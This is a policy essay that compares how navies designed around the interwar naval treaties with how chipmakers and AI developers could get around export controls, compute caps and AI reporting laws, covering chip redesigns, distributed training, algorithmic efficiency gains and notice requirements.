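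In 1933 Japan laid down *Taigei*, a large ship to supply submarines at sea. A June 1943 recognition sheet from the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence gives it a top speed of 20 knots, four 5-inch guns and three aircraft. The speed and the numbers of guns and aircraft are exactly the maximums for auxiliaries exempt from the treaty's limits, so the designers probably worked from the treaty's list. The sheet still describes *Taigei* as a submarine tender, although Japan had put it back into service as the aircraft carrier *Ryūhō* seven months earlier. Another submarine support ship, *Tsurugizaki*, had become the carrier *Shōhō* in 1941. As carriers the two could make 26.5 and 28 knots, well above the 20-knot limit for exempt auxiliaries.

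Passenger liners could serve the same purpose. Article XIV of the 1922 treaty prohibited peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships to convert them into warships, except for strengthening decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. A Japanese shipping company laid down the liner *Izumo Maru* in November 1939. The navy bought it in February 1941, and by July 1942 it was the carrier *Hiyō*, with room for 53 aircraft. Japanese designers also planned the smaller *Nitta Maru* liners for conversion from the start.

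These liners date from after 1936, when no treaty bound Japan, so they are not examples of evasion. But they suggest Article XIV would have been hard to apply, because the most useful preparation for converting a liner into a carrier is a large, fast hull, which a shipping company has commercial reasons to want.

A compute cap faces a similar ambiguity, because some chips that are not sold for AI can still train it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft treaty applies to a group of chips based on how much computing it could do if configured for AI. If the naval treaties had treated liners this way, *Izumo Maru* would have counted as a potential carrier from the day it was launched. A rule this broad also covers many harmless machines. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that needs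 monitoring, which would include computers for weather forecasting.

### Chips designed for the American export rules

The American export controls on AI chips are the best recent example of what happens when a government sets a technical limit on a product that the manufacturer can redesign. They differ from a compute cap because they restrict sales to another country, while a cap would restrict everyone who signed it.

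The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for sale to China if it exceeded both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

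Nvidia kept its chips' computing speed the same but slowed the links between them. Its A800 was an A100, the company's leading chip before the H100, with the link speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with the link speed reduced from 900 to 400. Both were legal to sell and still good for training. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

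In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also set lower performance limits that depended on a chip's computing power per unit of area, with a limit of 1,600 for denser chips and 2,400 for less dense ones. Without these, buyers could have combined many small, dense chips that each fell below the main limit. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, below the 2,400 limit, and was not dense enough for the 1,600 limit to apply.

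The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than an H100 but could read its memory faster, which is useful for running a trained model. The new rule did not limit memory speed. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limit and enable AI in China, she would restrict its export the next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, when it cited the chip's memory and link speeds. It reversed course that July and said it would grant the licences.

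| Date | What the government measured | Chip on sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing performance and link speed, with a licence needed only above both limits | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Processing performance, and performance for the chip's area | H20 |
| April 2025 | Memory speed and link speed as well | H20, with a licence, from July |
| January 2026 | Processing performance and memory speed, plus a limit on the number sold | H200, with a licence |

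On 13 January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent sales in the United States. Some researchers estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own factories were expected to make that year. BIS had previously relied on a qualitative limit on how good each chip could be. It now allowed a much better chip and added a quantitative limit on total shipments.

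BIS took about a year to deal with the A800 and about a year and a half to deal with the H20, while the naval powers needed eight years to redefine a carrier. BIS was faster because it can change its own rules, whereas the naval powers had to persuade each other. Scher and colleagues try to build some of that speed into their draft treaty, which would let the head of the technical body change the compute thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

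Whether the H20 was a loophole depends on what the rule was for. Tang and Tran argue that the American government has never decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or merely influence the conditions under which it develops. If the aim was to slow China down, sales of a chip with a sixth of the computing power were arguably an intended result. The H20 was more of a problem if the aim was to keep China below a fixed level, since a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

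### Why sixteen H100s

Scher and colleagues' draft requires any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The formula for training time, T = C / (N × P × u), shows what a developer could do with a cluster just small enough to avoid this. Suppose the sixteen chips use 16-bit arithmetic and achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed. A run of 10^22 FLOP then takes

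10^22 / (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds

or about 18 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues' shorter times, a week and two years, assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak. On either assumption, the owner of an undeclared cluster could exceed 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, but would wait years to reach the ban at 10^24. The chips would probably be obsolete by then.

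Lowering the limit to eight H100s would double those times, and Scher and colleagues say this might become necessary. They chose sixteen partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find and very few private individuals own sixteen chips.

Manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of eight. Two servers contain exactly sixteen chips and are exempt, but the draft lists three servers in the same building as a cluster that needs monitoring. If the rule came into force, many companies would probably buy two servers, just as navies built 10,000-ton cruisers, and most would have nothing to hide. The danger is that someone could use many exempt clusters for a single training run.

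The draft tries to prevent this through its definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Governments may not split up clusters or move chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Training one model at ten exempt sites would therefore be a breach, whereas *Ryūjō* exploited a loophole. But the breach would be harder to detect, because other navies could see a carrier's flight deck, while ten small clusters working together look much like ten working separately.

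### Training across several sites

In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different data, and the groups combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of adjustments in 16-bit numbers is 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a 25-gigabit-per-second link would take 46 seconds, and a run can have hundreds of thousands of steps. Newer methods let each site take many steps between exchanges and compress the data it sends, so an ordinary internet connection is enough.

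Prime Intellect, an American company, used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on computers on three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2025 the company made INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning on scattered machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. In a larger run in early 2026, participants who were free to join over the internet trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and nearly half the threshold for Scher and colleagues' ban.

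These groups worked openly and with volunteers, which a government hiding a run could not do. Still, Covenant-72B suggests that slow connections alone will not keep training below 10^24 FLOP. Ten clusters of sixteen H100s would reach that total in about six months, plus some delay from the connections between them, while one cluster would take about five years.

The draft also limits the memory attached to the chips in an exempt cluster to 1,280 gigabytes. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so one site could hold a model of up to 80 billion parameters. This prevents a violator from placing a much larger model at every site. However, a model the size of Covenant-72B would just fit, and a developer can also use more compute on a smaller model by training it on more data.

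Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected a ban on large runs to push violators towards this kind of training. Lawful developers would keep using a few very large data centres, while a state that wanted to cheat could spread the work over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips. They concluded that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. One alternative they proposed is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but an external link only fast enough to carry the text a finished model reads and writes. That would hamper ordinary training much more than the newer methods, which were designed for slow links.

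Dividing work is a problem for cloud companies too. Tang and Tran report a discussion in a working group at their American think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. If a customer can split a job among ten clusters, some members said, a provider may have to set its monitoring threshold at a tenth of the size of the job it wants to catch. Providers would also have to compare accounts for signs that several customers were the same one, such as shared payment details or matching hours of use. Most of the people under closer watch would be researchers and companies doing nothing wrong. Other members thought the burden would be small, because ordinary jobs use so much less computing power than frontier training that nearly all of them would fall below even a lower threshold.

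### Renting chips abroad

A developer can also rent chips in another country. According to Tang and Tran, renting has become the easiest option for companies that American rules prevent from buying the best chips, and some Chinese customers have hidden their identity behind intermediaries. H200 licences require the buyer to disclose who will use the chips remotely. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act that would extend export controls to cloud services, but Congress was still considering it in February 2026.

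Rented chips are in some ways easier to control than exported ones. The provider already measures each customer's use to bill them, and it can cut off access immediately. But the provider may be in a country with looser rules, and stricter American rules could lead customers to rent from foreign companies or buy their own chips.

The negotiators of 1922 had anticipated the naval version of this. No party could acquire a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons, and none could be built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party. Britain could not order an oversized battleship from a shipyard in a non-signatory country, and a British shipyard could not build one for a non-signatory customer. The parties also promised not to sell or give their warships to foreign navies.

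Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above the cap by a government that has signed or by anyone in its jurisdiction. Customers from other countries could still rent chips in a member state, but inspectors would monitor those chips like any others. Inspectors could not monitor data centres in countries that had not signed, so the draft would also generally bar members from selling those countries AI chips or the machines that make them.

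## Getting more from each ton and each FLOP

A navy can obey every limit in a treaty and still grow stronger by fitting better engines and torpedoes into the tonnage it has, or by spending its money on weapons the treaty does not count. Gaining strength this way, through better or different technology rather than more of the limited quantity, is qualitative substitution. It differs from designing a ship around a category line, because a longer-ranged torpedo is worth having with or without a treaty. AI developers do something similar when they learn to train an equally good model with fewer operations, but their methods have improved much faster than naval technology did.

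### Torpedoes, aircraft and night fighting

The treaties limited the weight of ships and the calibre of guns, but not the range of torpedoes. In 1935 the Japanese navy introduced the Type 93, which burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of compressed air. According to the encyclopedia article *Type 93 torpedo*, it could travel 22 kilometres at about 49 knots, or 40 kilometres at a slower speed. The navy announced a maximum range of 11 kilometres at 42 knots.

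Even a treaty that counted torpedoes would not have measured how effective they were. Japan expected to face a larger American battle fleet and planned to sink part of it in night torpedo attacks before the main battle. Its crews trained hard for this, and at Savo Island in August 1942 Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in one night. American submarines had the Mark 14, a torpedo so faulty that a perfect right-angled hit was more likely to be a dud, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*. It became reliable only in early 1944.

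Aircraft improved even more. The 1922 treaty limited the tonnage of carriers but not the number or quality of their aircraft. *Lexington* entered service in 1927 with biplanes and fought in 1942 with metal monoplanes that carried heavier bombs much further.

The treaties directly caused some of these changes. Japan, like the United States, converted two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into large carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Other changes would probably have happened without the treaties. Japanese torpedo craft had already attacked at night in 1904, and shipyards adopted welding for merchant ships as well as warships because it saved weight.

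Tight budgets make the treaties' effect harder to isolate, because a navy short of money wants more from each ship even if no treaty limits it. *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) describes how the British, Japanese and American navies after 1919 had to fit new technology into their doctrine and organisation, and also cope with treaties and reduced spending together. In *Book Review*, on the history *Warships After Washington*, Nofi notes that the United States let its fleet fall below the permitted level to save money, while Japan built up to the limit. The treaty was therefore a tighter constraint on Japan, where designers went furthest to save weight.

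The treaty gave Britain and the United States the same ceiling for carriers and a reason to build them, so it can't explain why naval aviation succeeded in the US Navy and did less well in the Royal Navy. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) attributes the American success to a mixture of technology, operations and organisation. For most of the interwar period, the Royal Air Force, rather than the navy, controlled British naval aircraft.

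### *Tomozuru*, March 1934

The designers of Japan's *Chidori*-class torpedo boats asked too much of a small hull, and one of the boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized. The navy had wanted a 1,000-ton destroyer, but the 1930 treaty capped its total destroyer tonnage, so it built torpedo boats small enough to be exempt. These details come from Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a case study in a Japanese database of engineering failures.

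The navy asked for 30 knots, a range of 3,000 miles, three 12.7-centimetre guns and four torpedo tubes. Designers saved weight with light alloys and welding, and made the engines as light as they could. But the guns sat in the same turrets that destroyers used, and these added weight high up in the ship, as did the elaborate equipment that each department at headquarters wanted.

The shipyard had warning of the danger. After launching *Chidori* in April 1933, it found the boat 30 tons heavier than planned, with its centre of gravity 30 centimetres too high. On trials that autumn, a moderate turn at 28 knots made the boat roll more than 30 degrees. After the yard added bulges to the sides, the boat passed its tests and the navy accepted it.

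*Tomozuru*, the third of the class, was finished on 24 February 1934. On 12 March it was practising a night attack in rough weather off Sasebo when the commander called off the exercise. Its signal light went out at 4:12 a.m. on the way home, and searchers found it upside down that afternoon. Rescuers found some of the crew still alive inside, but one hundred men died, including the captain. The ship had been carrying a full load of torpedoes above but little fuel or water low in the hull.

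The news reached New Zealand within a day. The Evening Post's *All Hands Lost* (1934) reported the capsizing on 13 March and gave the boat's tonnage, though it wrongly said that everyone had died. The cause stayed secret. Japan reviewed the stability of its whole fleet, made a separate plan for each ship and carried out the alterations in 1934 and 1935. It also redesigned ships under construction. The rebuilding removed much of the firepower that had made the *Chidori* class attractive. Military Wiki, a volunteer-written site, lists *Chidori* in November 1934 with two torpedo tubes instead of four and slightly smaller guns.

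### The Fourth Fleet storm, September 1935

On 26 September 1935 a typhoon caught part of the Japanese fleet on manoeuvres about 250 miles east of Honshu. The waves broke the bows off two large destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*, and many sailors died. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* describes how every ship in the storm suffered some damage. They included three that Japan had designed with treaty limits in mind: the carrier *Ryūjō*, whose bridge was damaged; the cruiser *Mogami*, whose welded bow began to fail; and the submarine tender *Taigei*, which leaned more than 50 degrees and let in water.

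The navy had been warned this time too. In July an officer found wrinkles in the plating of *Murakumo*, another destroyer of the same type, and concluded that the class was too weak to take part in the manoeuvres. His superior feared embarrassment so soon before they began, so the navy reinforced only *Murakumo*.

Designers at the time checked a hull's strength against a standard wave twenty times as long as it was high. The waves in the storm were about twice as steep, at roughly ten times as long as they were high. They raised the stress on these destroyers by 45 per cent amidships and 69 per cent near the bow, where designers had thinned the reinforcement to save weight. The ships had also come out heavier than planned. Investigators found that welding had weakened many ships, though it did not cause the breakages, and the navy went back to rivets for the most important joints. Workers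 stripped the plating and decks from most of the small ships to reinforce them. They finished most of the work by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938, after the treaties had expired.

Kobayashi blames the treaties for pushing the navy to put too much on each hull. The link is direct for *Tomozuru*. It is weaker for the broken destroyers, which had entered service seven years earlier, before any treaty limited destroyer tonnage. Japan made them powerful partly to make up for its smaller battle fleet, but that was a policy choice. Navies also overloaded ships when no treaty limited them. In December 1944, for example, a typhoon sank three American destroyers with nearly empty fuel tanks.

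### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

AI researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Both better algorithms and better data contribute to this fall. One method is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at successive dates, and draw a line through them. Another is to fit a statistical model relating compute, date and score.

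The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, has a main estimate of sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averaged the trend lines. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses tenfold once later stages of training are included.

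*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the latest figure, about 2.5-fold. This figure measures something slightly different, because half its weight comes from the fall in the computation needed to run a model rather than to train it.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Statistical model, 2012–2023 |
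| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | Statistical model on combined test scores |
| MIRI | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200×, around a forecast of 20× | Lines through the most efficient models |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | Judgement from earlier estimates |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | Weighted average of four estimates |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute, and extrapolating from a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

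MIRI's 60-fold figure has a related problem. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong objected that the figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both used a lot of compute for what they could do, so later models look very efficient beside them. The objection matters less for a cap than for the study of algorithms, since a violator matching an inefficient model would also need much less compute than the original used.

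Some of the measured progress may depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Switching from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which current language models use, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. This switch and a better balance between model size and data could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Tadepalli calculated that innovations that help equally at every scale contributed only about a 2.6-fold gain in eleven years.

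If that pattern holds, a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as scaling, because developers would not reach the sizes at which some new methods improve efficiency. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated the results to 10^23. It also did not test improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress.

### What a fixed cap permits after three years

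If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a run at the cap achieves what once took

cap × r^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after three years a developer that keeps to a cap of 10^25 FLOP can train a model that would have needed 10^25 × 3^3, or about 2.7 × 10^26, FLOP at the start. At Tadepalli's rate the figure is about 1.6 × 10^26, and at Ho's it is 10^28, ten times the highest cap in the proposals.

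Those proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. That is about six years of progress at threefold a year, or three years at tenfold, so choosing the lowest cap instead of the highest gains three to six years. Scher and Thiergart calculate that progress of about threefold a year would also cut the hardware needed for the same training from 10,000 H100s in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2024.

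No naval engineer could triple a warship's fighting power per ton in a year. *Tomozuru* capsized with 30 extra tons and a centre of gravity 30 centimetres too high. Training a model more efficiently carries no comparable risk, and the resulting model is often smaller and cheaper to run.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger one, can appear to save a great deal of training compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) tested a distilled model with 8 billion parameters on a mathematics competition. It scored 86 per cent, slightly more than a model with 235 billion parameters that had used nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. The larger model has only about 29 times as many parameters, so the compute figure for the smaller model almost certainly leaves out both its original training and the compute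 spent on its teacher.

Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, imitating existing models does not produce abilities beyond theirs. Distillation would help states below a cap catch up with the best older models more than it would help anyone pass them.

Reinforcement learning has raised what the best models can do. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models, which use it to learn to work through problems in steps, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, with a smaller model. Most proposed caps would count the operations used in reinforcement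 learning, so a developer at the limit could do more of it only by doing less of other training. Growth in reinforcement learning may also slow. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that developers expected to run short of computing capacity if they kept expanding it at the early 2025 rate for more than a year or two.

A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer, by reasoning at length or trying a problem many times and choosing the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 with enough computation when the model is used. These figures are illustrative, but the tradeoff is real. One estimate that Tadepalli cites implies that cutting training compute a hundredfold would require ten to a hundred times as much computation for each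 answer. A company with a billion users could hardly afford that, but a government using the model for a few important problems could.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that adds the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to run the model, each with its own weight. This measure would track a model's ability more closely than training compute alone. But before training, an inspector could not know how much compute will be used to run the model, because that depends on what people later do with it.

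### The dispute over compute as a proxy

In 2024 Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable. Ansari goes further and says that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. The European threshold and the American one, since revoked, both don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. Pistillo and Villalobos had already described other ways to stay below a threshold, including building on an existing model or expanding it.

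*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier but only 32 per cent across all the models, so it predicted the best available performance far better than the performance of a particular model. One company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than fortyfold.

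A cap is meant to limit the best performance, so the first result supports having one. But the compute behind the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold in that period, so other factors could make little difference. A cap would stop that growth, and any further progress would have to come from efficiency. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score had already fallen fiftyfold.

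Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. A model that crosses one comes to a regulator's attention, and its developer's obligations then depend on closer study. This answers Hooker well if the threshold only triggers reporting, because a mistake leads to an unnecessary evaluation. It is a much weaker defense of a cap, which forbids the training run before anyone can evaluate the model.

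MIRI defends a cap on training compute by arguing that nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips. MIRI accepts that compute tracks ability only roughly, but says it would do so better if the treaty also restricted research on algorithms. Its case for a cap therefore depends partly on controlling research, which is harder than controlling compute.

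### Keeping a cap effective

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can without a full vote of Parliament. A fixed schedule needs a reliable estimate of the rate of progress, which nobody has. If the treaty divides the cap by three each year and the true rate is tenfold, the cap will be 37 times too loose after three years. With the two rates swapped, it will be 37 times too strict.

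Even a correct schedule for lowering the cap would eventually affect ordinary work. If the cap had to fall threefold each year, it would go from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in just over four years. MIRI chose 10^22 as its monitoring threshold partly so that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident.

Capability tests could replace the fixed schedule. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use them to recalibrate the cap, but not as the main trigger for a halt, because tests miss unknown dangers. Recalibrating this way looks practical. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the highest scores attainable at each level of pre-training compute, and got nearly the same result with about a fifth of the testing effort. A treaty body could repeat such tests every few months, but it would still be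 relying on benchmarks that developers can train for, and it would learn about an improvement only after somebody had used it.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research, including work on better general-purpose training and on training across many sites. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks some such restriction is probably necessary for any pause longer than a few months. The draft treaty's list of approved methods would be easier to enforce than the research limits, because inspectors could check a declared run for algorithms newer than the agreement.

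Secret research would be much harder to find. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which might work because few people can advance the frontier and a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and states may refuse to open classified programmes. The Type 93 torpedo is a discouraging precedent, because Japan kept its real range secret for years even though the navy had to build it, test it and train with it.

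AI systems may also take over the research. Globaia reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, though METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like. At twice the speed, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become ninefold. In Tadepalli's model, AI research accelerates without additional chips or people in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. Because existing models would still be in use, inspectors under the draft by Scher and colleagues would have to look for forbidden research done by software as well as by people.

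The remaining option is to accept that a cap only delays progress. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined gain of fifteenfold. A cap on compute would leave only the threefold gain from efficiency, so a year's progress would take about two and a half years. If efficiency grew at Ho's tenfold rate, a year's progress would take 1.7 years under a cap. If research restrictions cut the efficiency gain to 1.5-fold a year, the fifteenfold gain would take nearly seven years, so after the first few years these restrictions would matter more than the exact level of the cap.

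## What had to be reported, and when

None of the naval treaties provided for inspectors, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators had considered a control agency. Each power relied on its naval attachés and on what the other powers had to tell it. The treaty of 1922 required the powers to report a few facts about the largest ships. By 1936 a navy had to describe almost any new warship in detail four months before building it. The European Union and several American states now have reporting laws for the largest AI models, but most of the duties apply when a developer releases a model, after the main training is over.

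### Reports after construction had begun

A power that replaced a capital ship or an aircraft carrier had to tell the others five things under the 1922 treaty. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States lists them:

- the names of the ships to be replaced
- the date on which the government authorised the new ones
- the date of laying each keel (the backbone of the hull, where construction starts)
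- the standard displacement and main dimensions of each new ship
- the date of completion, with the displacement and dimensions as built

The power had to send all this "promptly", a word the treaty did not define. It did not have to report the guns, although the treaty limited those too.

Cruisers were missing from the list, even though navies competed mainly in cruisers during the 1920s. Article XVI, by contrast, covered every warship that a yard in a member country built for a country outside the treaty. Britain, for example, had to notify Washington and Tokyo if a British yard laid down a cruiser for Chile, but not if it laid down the same cruiser for the Royal Navy.

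Article 10 of the 1930 treaty, in the text on NavWeaps, extended reporting to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Governments had to report a ship's type, displacement, dimensions and largest gun calibre within a month of laying its keel, and again within a month of completing it. They did not have to report ships exempt from the limits, so Japan could leave the *Chidori* torpedo boats undeclared. For *Mogami*, Japan had to report the calibre of the guns but not their number, which was fifteen.

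### Four months' notice

The 1936 treaty, which NavWeaps also reproduces, required notice before construction. In the first four months of each year, every government sent the others its building programme, with the number of ships in each category and the largest gun each would carry. It then sent fifteen details of each ship, including its displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed, fuel, torpedo tubes, aircraft, and the number and calibre of all guns of 3 inches or more. These details did not include the thickness of the armour.

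The yard could not lay the keel until four months after both documents had reached every other party. The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so the wait was 120 days. The government had to send the particulars again, for the ship as built, within a month of completion.

If a navy made an important change to the design before laying the keel, it had to give notice of the change and wait another four months. After the keel was down, a change only had to appear in the report due the following January. A navy could therefore declare one design, lay the keel and then switch to another. If it switched early in January, the other navies might not hear about it for a year.

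The treaty also required governments to list their auxiliaries and small warships, with the purpose of each, and to give four months' notice before altering a finished ship in a way that moved it into another category. Japan had made use of both kinds of ship under the earlier rules. The notice rule would have covered both *Mogami*'s 8-inch guns and the conversion of *Taigei* into a carrier, but Japan never signed the treaty.

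Because Japan was outside the treaty, the other powers had reason to keep their notices secret. The treaty made each notice confidential until the government that sent it chose to publish it.

Governments seem to have valued this information even when it wasn't tied to limits. The signatories of the 1936 treaty added a protocol expressing their hope that the notices would continue after the treaty expired. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the British Admiralty wanted the 1935 agreement with Germany partly to get reliable information about German building. Turkey's pacts with Greece in 1930 and the Soviet Union in 1931 set no ratio, because the fleets and coastlines were too different to compare. Each side promised only to give six months' notice before ordering or laying down a warship.

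### Why earlier notice is worth more

The 1936 rule moved notification forward by only about five months, from one month after the keel was laid to four months before. This was a modest gain for a battleship that took three years or more to build, but it meant that other governments were notified while the ship was still a set of drawings. If one of them objected to the design or asked how the navy had calculated the displacement, the designers could change the drawings cheaply. Once the yard had ordered the armour and begun the hull, the navy had a strong reason to defend what it was building.

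Advance notice also made a breach easier to recognise. Under the 1936 rule, an unreported keel was a breach on the day it was laid, whatever the ship would eventually weigh, whereas under the 1930 rule an attaché who saw one could not complain until the month allowed for reporting it had passed. It was far easier for him to see that a ship was under construction than to tell whether it would displace 35,000 tons or 38,000.

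Both arguments are stronger for AI training. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 28 hours on 10,000 H100s, so under a rule like the one from 1930, the report could arrive four weeks after the run finished. By then the developer, or a thief, could have copied the model.

Requiring advance notice delays work. A 120-day wait adds little to the three years needed to build a ship, but it could double the time needed for a training run that lasts a few months. Developers also change their methods during a run, and if every important change restarted the waiting period, some runs would never finish. Notice also helps rivals plan. The United States responded to *Mogami* with the *Brooklyn* class, and a company that describes its next model in advance might expect competitors to respond with models of their own.

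### AI reporting laws in December 2026

The following laws set reporting thresholds and not caps, so a developer that exceeds them may carry on training.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, and the developer may argue that the model is not dangerous enough for the extra duties. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so many should know before training starts that they will cross the threshold. The rule is therefore the closest in current law to the notice of 1936, although a developer does not have to wait for a reply.

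The Commission must protect trade secrets but publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and post a report before releasing a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents.

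The risk assessments sent to the state cover models the company uses internally. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reports to the state are confidential. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation. That would buy about 32 H100s at 2025 prices, a small sum for a company that trains models on thousands of them.

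New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers have to register by then. Registration is already open, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to integer arithmetic would not help a developer stay below the threshold.

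A developer has to publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report covers details such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The report does not have to include the amount of training compute, even though that amount determines which developers have to publish one.

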